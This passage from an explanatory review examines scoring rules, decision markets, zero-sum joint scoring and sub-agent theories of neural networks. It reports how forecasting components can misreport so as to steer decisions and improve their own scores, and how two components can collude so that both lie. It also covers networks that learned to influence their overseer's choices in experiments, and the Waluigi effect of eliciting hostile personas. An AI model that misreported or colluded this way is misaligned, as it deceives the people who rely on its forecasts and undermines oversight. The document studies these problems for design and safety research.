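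This protection depends on the components changing their reports separately. If the ten components are samples from one model, training changes all of them at once, and the model has the full influence of 0.5. A supervising model that issues the final forecast also has full influence, however many components it reads.

### Forecasts for actions not taken

In many systems, a forecast affects the event through one identifiable decision. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients is self-consistent, because the hospital gives extra care if the forecast is 0.9, which lowers the risk to 0.2, and withholds it if the forecast is 0.2, which leaves the risk at 0.9. Repeated retraining would make the forecast alternate between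 the two. The forecast with the best expected Brier score, 0.13, is 0.7, the highest value at which the hospital still withholds the extra care.

The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, of the risk with care and the risk without it. Each is conditional on a specific action, so the forecast no longer changes the probability it describes. The hospital then chooses the action with the lower risk.

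But the hospital will observe only one outcome, so it can score only one of the two forecasts. If a component honestly reports 0.2 with care and 0.9 without, the patient gets care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If it instead reports 0.95 with care and 0.9 without, the hospital withholds care and scores only the honest 0.9, for an expected Brier score of 0.09. The false forecast improves the component's expected score and goes undetected.

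Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can prevent this when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so correctly predicting death gets the same score as correctly predicting survival. Whenever the better action has the less predictable result, a single component scores higher if the decision maker takes the worse action.

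### Decision markets and random choice

A decision market has the same weakness. Robin Hanson proposed running a separate prediction market for each possible action, choosing the action with the best price, and cancelling all trades in the other markets. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The prices are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and a trader believes B's price is correct but A's should be 70%.

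If the trader is honest, the manager hires B and cancels the trades in A's market, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and cancels the false trades in B's market, and the trader profits from correcting A's price.

Their remedy is to choose the action at random, with some chance of every action, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the hospital gives care with probability 0.95 and withholds it with probability 0.05. An honest component's expected penalty is

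0.95 × (0.16/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the component cannot gain by changing them. Each action's forecast counts at full weight, and misreporting either one raises the penalty.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action only if each action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the hospital never withholds care, and two components disagree only about what would happen if it did. Both would then get the same expected score for any given report, so at least one has no strict incentive to report its own belief.

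The lottery requires the hospital to sometimes do what it believes is wrong. With a probability of 0.05, it would withhold useful care from one patient in twenty. Reducing the probability to 0.001 spares most of those patients but multiplies the scores in the rare cases by 1,000, and the possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In training, such rare and heavily weighted examples would also make learning slow and noisy. The component must also believe that the hospital will follow the lottery even after reading forecasts that show which action is better.

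*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes three mechanisms that avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against proxies rather than observed outcomes. To use them, a builder would need a good proxy for the result of each action.

### Paying for good results

Another way to avoid the lottery is to give up symmetry and reward the component more when the outcome is good. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a component that recommends an action, forecasts its result, and receives shares in the decision maker's success. If a share is worth 1 when the patient survives, its expected value is 0.8 with care and 0.1 without, so the component recommends care.

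The component can also reveal how much it expects the recommendation to achieve. Suppose it may buy any quantity m of shares, including fractions, at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily, so that the total cost is m²/2. If it believes the chance of survival is s, its expected profit is

ms − m²/2,

which is highest when m equals s. It therefore buys 0.8 shares if it recommends care, for an expected profit of 0.32. Recommending no care would bring only 0.005.

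The method can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. Suppose the decision maker values full recovery at 1, survival with a disability at 0.5, and death at 0. An 80% chance of recovery with a 20% chance of death has an expected value of 0.8, and so does a 60% chance of recovery with a 40% chance of disability. Any scheme that strictly rewarded the component for distinguishing these two cases would also give it a reason to recommend actions with predictable results.

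A scheme with several components must not let them bet against the project, because a component that profits from failure has a reason to recommend bad actions. The system must also be able to judge how good the result was. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that an outcome may change the decision maker's preferences or ability to report them honestly. But the builder only has to rate the outcome that occurs, which is easier than valuing every possible outcome in advance.

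A system can recover the full forecast by splitting the job between two components. One recommends an action and earns shares in the result. The other sees the recommendation, forecasts what will follow, and is scored with a proper scoring rule. The second component's forecast must not affect whether the system follows the recommendation, or that component will again have an incentive to steer the decision.

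### Paying components for beating one another

Hudson's joint scoring rule rewards each component with its own score under a proper scoring rule minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. With two components and the Brier score, each component's reward is the other's Brier penalty minus its own.

This removes the gain from steering the outcome. If the hospital withholds care, an honest component's expected penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.09, but so does an equally well-informed honest rival's, so the difference between them is zero under either action. Each component's score is still proper for the action taken because it depends on the size of the lead, unlike in a winner-takes-all contest.

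The system also needs a decision rule that prevents one false forecast from blocking a good action. Hudson's main version uses the most favourable forecast for each action, which in the hospital example is the lowest risk any component reports. In the table, both components estimate the risks correctly and report their estimates unchanged, including 0.9 for the risk without care.

| Component A's forecast with care | Component B's forecast with care | Decision | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
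|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | Care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | No care | 0 | 0 |

If only A misreports, B's honest forecast still leads to care, and A loses heavily. If both misreport, each can gain 0.56 by switching to an honest forecast, so joint misreporting is not stable. A falsely favourable forecast fails for a similar reason. If A reports that the risk without care is only 0.1, the hospital withholds care, and B wins because it reported 0.9.

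Hudson proves that if two or more components all know the true probabilities, every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no component gains by changing its own) leads to the best action and honest forecasts for that action. Hudson also proves that the only symmetric scores with this property are zero-sum scores of this form, apart from terms that a component cannot affect. The components have no incentive to misreport their forecasts for actions the system does not take, but they have only a limited incentive to make those forecasts accurate, because a rival can exploit only large errors.

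Averaging the components' forecasts before choosing also works with two components, provided that the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with more. Suppose care lowers the risk only from 0.9 to 0.8, and ten components all correctly report the risk without care but falsely report a risk of 1 with care. The hospital withholds care. If one component corrects its forecast to 0.8, the average falls only to 0.98, and the hospital still withholds care. To change the decision on its own, that component would have to report a risk below 0.1 with care, even if it also raised its forecast without care to 1. A forecast below 0.1 would be further from the true risk than the false forecast of 1. Using the most favourable forecast for each action avoids this problem, but with ten noisy components it also favours actions that one of them happens to be too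 optimistic about.

### What the experiments found

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a preprint, reports experiments with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker usually chose actions that looked good according to the networks' forecasts. Hudson let the training signal pass through that choice, so the networks could learn to influence it.

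Networks with an ordinary score learned to influence the choice. Their forecasts for the chosen action became the most accurate of all, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving when that accuracy began to fall. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising.

Hudson also tried to remove the behaviour from networks that had already learned it. Competition with an identical, frozen copy worked about as well as blocking the training signal from passing through the decision, since the two methods make nearly the same changes to the network. A builder who can block the signal gains little from competition with an exact copy. Competition between two slightly different versions of one network removed the behaviour faster and more completely. Zero-sum scoring matters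 more when the incentive comes from selection or from a model's own search for high-scoring forecasts, but these experiments did not test those cases.

No language model was tested, so the results do not show whether one would respond to the reward the same way. Hudson suggests testing in more complex environments, especially with real data, as a next step. A comment in the discussion thread *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* also concedes that the method is hard to fit into pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from existing text. The model's predictions do not affect that text, so the competition has no influence to correct.

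### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The proofs assume that the components have the same information. Suppose component B has no information about the patient and reports 0.5 for both actions, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Component A's expected reward is then 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 with care and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 without, so A again has an incentive to steer the hospital away from care. If the hospital averages the forecasts, A can do this by reporting 1 with care and 0.9 without. The averages are then 0.75 and 0.70, so the hospital withholds care.

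Giving the same documents to two copies of one model makes their knowledge more equal. But copies also share mistakes, and neither gains anything by exposing a mistake they share. So the components that suit this scheme are poor choices for improving a pool's accuracy.

The table of rewards also shows why collusion is a danger. Two components earn zero if both lie, the same as if both are honest. Each could gain by breaking the agreement, but a small outside reward for the worse action may be enough to keep them both lying if they can coordinate or punish a defector. Training both copies on their total reward would not stop this, because the total is always zero, as in zero-sum wagers. Each update must instead treat the rival's forecast as fixed, as Hudson's experiments did.

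### What a builder can do first

The builder should first test whether the forecasts influence events, for example by withholding them on a random half of similar questions and comparing how often the event happens in each half. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.1 in the probability of an event that happens about half the time takes roughly 400 questions in each group. The builder can then score components only on the withheld questions, where a component can't improve its score by influencing the outcome. Those forecasts predict what will happen if nobody acts on them, so they are more useful for warnings than for planning.

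If the system must choose between actions and someone can reliably rate the results, using separate components for recommendation and forecasting is the more robust design, because the two don't need to know the same things. Zero-sum scoring is worth testing when nobody can rate the results directly but a person can compare the forecasts and say which outcome looks better. In either case, the builder should keep the forecasts for rejected actions. If the system later takes one of those actions in a similar situation, the outcome will provide a first check on forecasts that have never been scored.

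## Treating one network as a group of sub-agents

All the systems described so far have components that a builder put together and can list. Two theories describe a single system's beliefs as already being a combination, produced by parts that nobody had to install. In both theories, the parts have something to gain or lose, so they are sub-agents, meaning components with their own aims. The sub-agents form a logarithmic pool in one theory and trade in an internal market in the other.

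### Probabilities as preferences

Lee and colleagues describe an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They borrow the idea from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it seeks and acts to bring them about. In their example, a hungry agent gives a high probability to getting food. A sub-agent's welfare from an outcome is the log score of its distribution when that outcome happens. The whole network's distribution is the logarithmic pool of its sub-agents' distributions.

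This fits a text-generating language model better than it fits a forecaster. Raising a token's probability makes the model write that token more often, but raising the forecast that a company will file for a stock-market listing doesn't usually make the company file.

The theory's main quantity is the welfare gap. If sub-agent i has the distribution Pᵢ and the pool is P, the gap is

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o), summed over the outcomes o.

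The first sum is the sub-agent's expected welfare if outcomes follow the pool, and the second is its expected welfare if they follow its own distribution. A positive difference means the sub-agent gains by joining.

The formula uses the log score in an unusual way. When a builder scores a forecaster, the probabilities of the outcomes are fixed and the forecaster chooses what to report, so it does best by reporting honestly. In the welfare gap, the sub-agent's report is fixed and the probabilities vary, so its welfare is highest when the outcome it considers most probable is certain. For example, a sub-agent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 would do best if the pool gave that outcome a probability of 1.

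### Why someone always loses on a yes/no question

With two outcomes, let xᵢ be the sub-agent's probability of "yes" and x the pool's. The gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × (log-odds of xᵢ).

A sub-agent above 0.5 therefore gains only if the pool is higher than its forecast, and a sub-agent below 0.5 gains only if the pool is lower. If two equally weighted sub-agents forecast 0.6 and 0.9 on the listing question, their logarithmic pool is 0.786, so the first gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250. With forecasts of 0.4 and 0.9, both sub-agents lose.

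Changing the weights does not help, because the pool always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The same reasoning applies to larger groups and to linear pools. The sub-agent with the highest forecast loses if the pool is at 0.5 or above, and the one with the lowest forecast loses if it is below 0.5. So no group whose members give different forecasts on a yes/no question can satisfy all of them in this sense.

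### How everyone can gain with three outcomes

With three outcomes, two sub-agents can agree on which is most likely but disagree about the other two. The table shows such a pair, weighted equally.

| Distribution | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Welfare gap for each sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | |
| Second sub-agent | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 | +0.006 |
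| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.017 |

The first sub-agent's expected welfare is −0.386 under its own distribution, −0.381 under the logarithmic pool and −0.403 under the linear pool. The logarithmic pool makes C more likely because both sub-agents agree on it, and this gain slightly outweighs the first sub-agent's loss from moving some probability from A to B. The linear pool also moves probability from A to B, the first sub-agent's least preferred outcome, but leaves C at 0.90, so its welfare falls.

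A pool can raise the welfare of both sub-agents without being more accurate. If the true chances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the linear pool is exactly right, yet it lowers the welfare of both sub-agents. Their welfare is higher under the logarithmic pool, which overstates the chance of C. The gains also depend on how the outcomes are divided. If A and B are merged into one outcome, both sub-agents have the distribution (0.10, 0.90), and neither gains anything by joining the other. A builder who wants good forecasts therefore has no reason to look for components with positive welfare gaps.

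Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit all its members when their distributions differ. They first rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An average of differing distributions has a higher entropy than its members do on average, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. The weighted sum of the gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one sub-agent to decide alone. Each member risks having an opponent picked.

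Logarithmic pools of any size can succeed. In one construction, every sub-agent is nearly certain of one shared outcome and gives a small probability to a private one. With two sub-agents, the distributions might be (0.10, 0.001, 0.899) and (0.001, 0.10, 0.899), with the shared outcome last. The pool raises the shared outcome to 0.978, and each sub-agent gains 0.13. If the private probabilities are small enough, the construction works for any weights, as long as no sub-agent has all the weight.

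If the sub-agents in a group don't share a favourite outcome, there may be no weights that let all of them gain from pooling. Suppose three sub-agents each give 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the others. Each one gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.8, which cannot happen for all three. A pool that gives every outcome the same probability makes every sub-agent with any preference worse off, including these three.

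### Sub-agents inside sub-agents

The theory is meant to apply at every scale, so that a sub-agent can have sub-agents of its own. Two of its results support this. First, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, even if the weights are fixed in advance. Second, if a sub-agent splits into parts that pool to its old distribution and divide its old weight among themselves, the network's distribution stays the same.

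A sub-agent can benefit from membership in the group even when one of its own parts does not. The first sub-agent in the table, for example, gains 0.006, but it could consist of two equal parts, one with the distribution (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) and the other with roughly (0.216, 0.040, 0.744). Within the same overall pool, the first part loses 0.20 and the second gains 0.19. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person whose overall aims fit a group's but whose desire to sleep conflicts with the group's wish to be productive. Whether every sub-agent in a network gains can therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the network.

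They also prove that if a distribution can be divided so that every sub-agent gains, then so can any distribution close enough to it. They use this to argue that a small step of further training can preserve this property.

Lee and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot split into slightly different copies of itself that all gain, because the weighted gains cancel out when the differences are very small. But the proof requires an extra condition that symmetric pairs do not meet. For example, two agents with the nearly identical distributions (0.051, 0.049, 0.900) and (0.049, 0.051, 0.900) each gain about 0.00001. The theory therefore does not rule out trivial duplication in every case.

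### The Waluigi theorem

Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour, often through role-play. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation based on logarithmic pooling.

Suppose a model can give a helpful, a hostile or a neutral reply, and has three sub-agents with these probabilities:

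| Sub-agent | Helpful | Hostile | Neutral | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Waluigi | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third sub-agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the old weights, the model's distribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). Now suppose that training raises Luigi's weight to 0.3, while a penalty on change keeps the model's distribution the same. Something must then cancel Luigi's added push towards helpful replies. Raising Waluigi's weight to 0.3 and cutting the third sub-agent's to 0.4 does this exactly.

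For the general case, Lee and colleagues define a sub-agent's log profile as its log-probabilities minus their average under the model's distribution. When the weights change slightly, the change in the model's log-probabilities is approximately

Σ (change in weight of sub-agent i) × (log profile of sub-agent i).

If Luigi's weight rises and this sum must stay close to zero, the other changes in weight have to offset Luigi's profile. Adding weight to opposed sub-agents such as Waluigi can do this, but so can reducing the weight on other sub-agents that favour helpful replies. Waluigi's weight therefore doesn't have to rise.

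No update that keeps the model nearly unchanged can meet all the conditions of the paper's simplest version of the theorem, which appears to make Waluigi's rise unavoidable. That version assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed sub-agent and that no other sub-agent loses weight. Because the changes in weight must sum to zero, Luigi's extra weight could then come only from Waluigi, whose weight would fall. The more general bound is sound, and it is a meaningful constraint when the weight comes from roughly neutral sub-agents, as in the example. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues say more accurately that strengthening a good persona "may" strengthen its opposite.

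The theorem also depends on the model's behaviour barely changing. In the example, the chance of a hostile reply is 0.25 before and after training, so Waluigi's larger weight does not make hostile replies more likely. If training instead takes the 0.1 from the third sub-agent alone, the chance of a hostile reply falls to 0.217 and Waluigi's weight stays at 0.2. Developers train models to get changes of this kind. The Waluigi effect concerns what a later prompt can bring out, so a full explanation would also have to cover how prompts change the weights.

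### Bringing out bad behaviour in order to suppress it

A companion theorem compares two ways to make a harmful outcome less likely when training may change the model only slightly. One strengthens Luigi. The other, which Lee and colleagues call Waluigi shattering, first brings out the harmful persona and then suppresses it.

The proof is geometric. Training can move the model only along the log profiles of its existing sub-agents, so the largest possible reduction in the probability of harm is the limit on how far the model can change multiplied by the length of the harm's projection onto those directions. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the length is 0.3. Training can then lower the probability of harm by at most 0.03. If a newly elicited persona adds a component of 0.4 at right angles to the existing directions, the length grows to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the largest possible reduction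 rises to 0.05.

The calculation does not depend on the new persona being harmful. Any new direction that correlates with the harmful outcome, including a new kind of helpfulness, would also enlarge the projection. The comparison also leaves out the change to the model, and the risk, involved in bringing out the harmful persona. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters directly, so it may already be able to move in directions that reweighting a fixed set of sub-agents cannot reach.

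Lee and colleagues prove both theorems but report no measurements on a language model. An experiment would require training copies of one model by each method, with the same total change allowed, and then counting harmful replies to new prompts.

### Logical induction

The market theory began with a different problem. A reasoner with limited time may be unsure whether a mathematical statement is true, even when the answer follows from things it already knows. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires every provable statement to have a probability of 1. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed logical induction, in which the reasoner's probabilities are the prices in a market that runs as follows:

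1. Each day, a theorem prover adds some newly proven statements to a list.
2. The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement pays 1 if it is true.
3. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, look at the prices and choose how many shares to buy or sell. The amounts must change gradually as the prices change.
4. An accountant values each trader's holdings under every combination of truth values that the list still allows.

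A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind can exploit them.

The criterion forces the prices to become sensible over time. Suppose a statement costs 0.5 and its negation costs 0.4. A trader can buy both for 0.9, and exactly one of them will pay 1. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow forever, so the gaps have to close. Or suppose the market keeps charging 0.3 for the claim that the next computed digit of π is a 7, although only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader can sell one share, wait for the digit, and then sell the next, gaining an average of 0.2 per share. The price therefore has to move towards 0.1, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

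Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It merges the programs into one large trader and limits how much each program can lose, with smaller limits for those further down the list, so that the total stays finite. Each day it searches for prices that cap the large trader's gain, whatever turns out to be true. The cap is 1/2 on the first day and halves each day after that, so the large trader's total gain can never exceed 1. If one program could exploit the market, the large trader's gains would be unlimited too, so no program can.

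Such prices are guaranteed to exist because trades must change gradually with the price. A trader that buys at every price below 0.5 and sells at every price from 0.5 upwards trades at every price. If its purchases instead shrink to zero as the price approaches 0.5, there is a price at which it doesn't trade.

In the market of Kelly bettors described earlier, every trader needs a complete forecast, but a trader in logical induction can specialise. It can bet only that the prices of two related statements are inconsistent, without estimating whether either is true. The market can therefore learn from components that could not contribute to an ordinary pool. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for real problems. Logical induction describes an ideal reasoner, and the proof does not imply that a neural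 network works this way.

### Traders that also choose actions and values

Richard Ngo, one of the three authors of the pooling theory, has sketched a model that extends the internal market from beliefs to a whole agent. He builds on ideas from Garrabrant and from Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, and regards the result as a messy toy model. Its traders take part in three institutions at once:

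- In a prediction market, they bet on what the agent will observe.
- In an auction, they bid for control of the agent's actions over the next few steps.
- In an election, they spend money on votes that decide which actions earn reward and which states of the world count as valuable.

Traders earn money by predicting well and by taking actions that lead to reward. They spend it on bids, votes and the computation behind their trades. The agent's values therefore come to reflect the traders that have predicted or acted successfully. Traders that do similar calculations can save money on computation by merging. Ngo does not specify how mergers would work, and he considers the question hard.

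One objection is that a trader that can both act and bet could cause the events it has bet on, which is the performative prediction problem inside one agent. It might steer the agent into a dark room, where every observation is easy to predict, or create chaos that only it can foresee. Ngo replies that other traders would vote to give the dark room a low value, so the plan works only for a trader that already holds much of the wealth.

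Another objection is that a rich trader could vote to reward some easy task, collect the reward, and stay rich forever. Ngo answers that other traders would then bid for the right to do the task. If the task pays 10 and anyone can do it, the price of that right should rise to nearly 10, leaving almost no profit. He also suggests making extra votes increasingly expensive, so that ten times the influence might cost a hundred times as much. Critics doubt this is enough and suggest occasionally giving money to traders at random so that newcomers have a chance. Ngo accepts that some agents will fail in this way, as people do when they join cults, so he doesn't want a theory of agents to rule out such failures.

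### Coalitions or a single set of goals

Both of Ngo's projects are based on a view he calls coalitional agency, in which an intelligent agent is a group of cooperating sub-agents. In the standard alternative, an agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Ngo's argument starts with the merger of two such agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, each values every cake equally, and the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.6, she gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division is as good as any other, and a slight change could leave one of them with nothing. The merged agent cannot value fairness between the two.

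Defenders of the standard view answer that the example is unusual. If the value of a pile of cakes grows with the square root of its size, equal weights give Alice and Bob five each. Even with the original preferences, they could agree beforehand to give the cakes to whoever takes fewer resources to supply, and both could expect to do better. More generally, if no other arrangement would be better for both, the merged agent is maximising some weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo replies that such deals require trust. Whoever loses the toss has a reason to back out, and neither side can easily check the other's true goals, especially if those goals are encoded in a neural network. A coalition that leaves each member some power is safer to join, though it may waste resources.

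Critics also point out that some capable programs show no sign of sub-agents. A simple chess engine, for example, searches through moves and rates positions by a fixed formula. Ngo answers that chess is narrow enough for calculation to replace judgement. In messier settings, he argues, an agent benefits if a rough heuristic can block a clever plan even when the heuristic can't refute the plan in detail. He expects the two views to agree only for agents that plan about the real world as precisely as an engine plans in chess. He also thinks the division into sub-agents ends at simple units with a narrow task, such as picking up a cup within the next second.

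### Whether anyone can find the sub-agents

The pooling theory guarantees that sub-agents exist for almost any distribution, which makes their existence weak evidence of anything. A network that forecasts 0.7 on a yes/no question could be an equally weighted logarithmic pool of any of these pairs:

| One sub-agent | The other sub-agent |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

The first pair mostly agrees and the last pair strongly disagrees, but the forecast is the same. An auditor who sees only the forecast cannot tell which pair the network contains, or whether it contains any such parts.

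Lee and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and write that the sub-agents need not be understandable to people or correspond to any particular circuit in a trained model. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for directions in a probability model. If a network does represent such components, the theorems constrain how those components' weights can change. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the mathematics, but it is still an open question whether the theory describes any existing network.

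In the general form of the theory, a sub-agent's welfare can instead be any function of the outcome, separate from its probabilities, and the result for two outcomes no longer holds. For example, one sub-agent might give a listing a 0.9 chance but prefer that it not happen, while another gives it 0.1 and prefers that it happen. Pooling them equally gives 0.5, which raises the expected welfare of both. But if the network only forecasts the listing, each sub-agent gains only a more comforting belief. The rise in expected welfare is a real benefit only when the network's distribution also determines what happens.

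The link to a network's internal parts is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues motivate the logarithmic pool with methods that split a network's parameters into a sum of simpler pieces. But the logits of these pieces generally don't sum to the network's logits, because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly. Removing one piece can also change what the others contribute.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found parts with recognisable roles. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening some of these features changed how the model behaved. This shows that a network can contain separable influences on its output, but not that a feature has a probability distribution over outcomes or a stake that it would gain or lose.

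Ngo has proposed to close this gap in stages. He would first work out how sub-agents should interact according to the theory, then search networks' weights and activations for those patterns, map any sub-agents he finds, and monitor them for signs of lying or other unusual behaviour. He was still working on the theory when he proposed this. Sceptics expect today's networks to be too disorganised for the search to succeed, while supporters expect the structure to become clearer as systems grow more capable.

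A fair test would fix a small set of sub-agents in advance and use them on many prompts. Any single output can be divided among sub-agents in countless ways, but a few fixed distributions, with weights that follow a simple rule, could easily fail to predict the network's answers to new prompts. The analyst could then weaken the part of the network identified with one sub-agent and check whether the output shifts as the pool predicts. If a standard interpretability method without sub-agents predicts the shift equally well, adding sub-agents has not improved the prediction.
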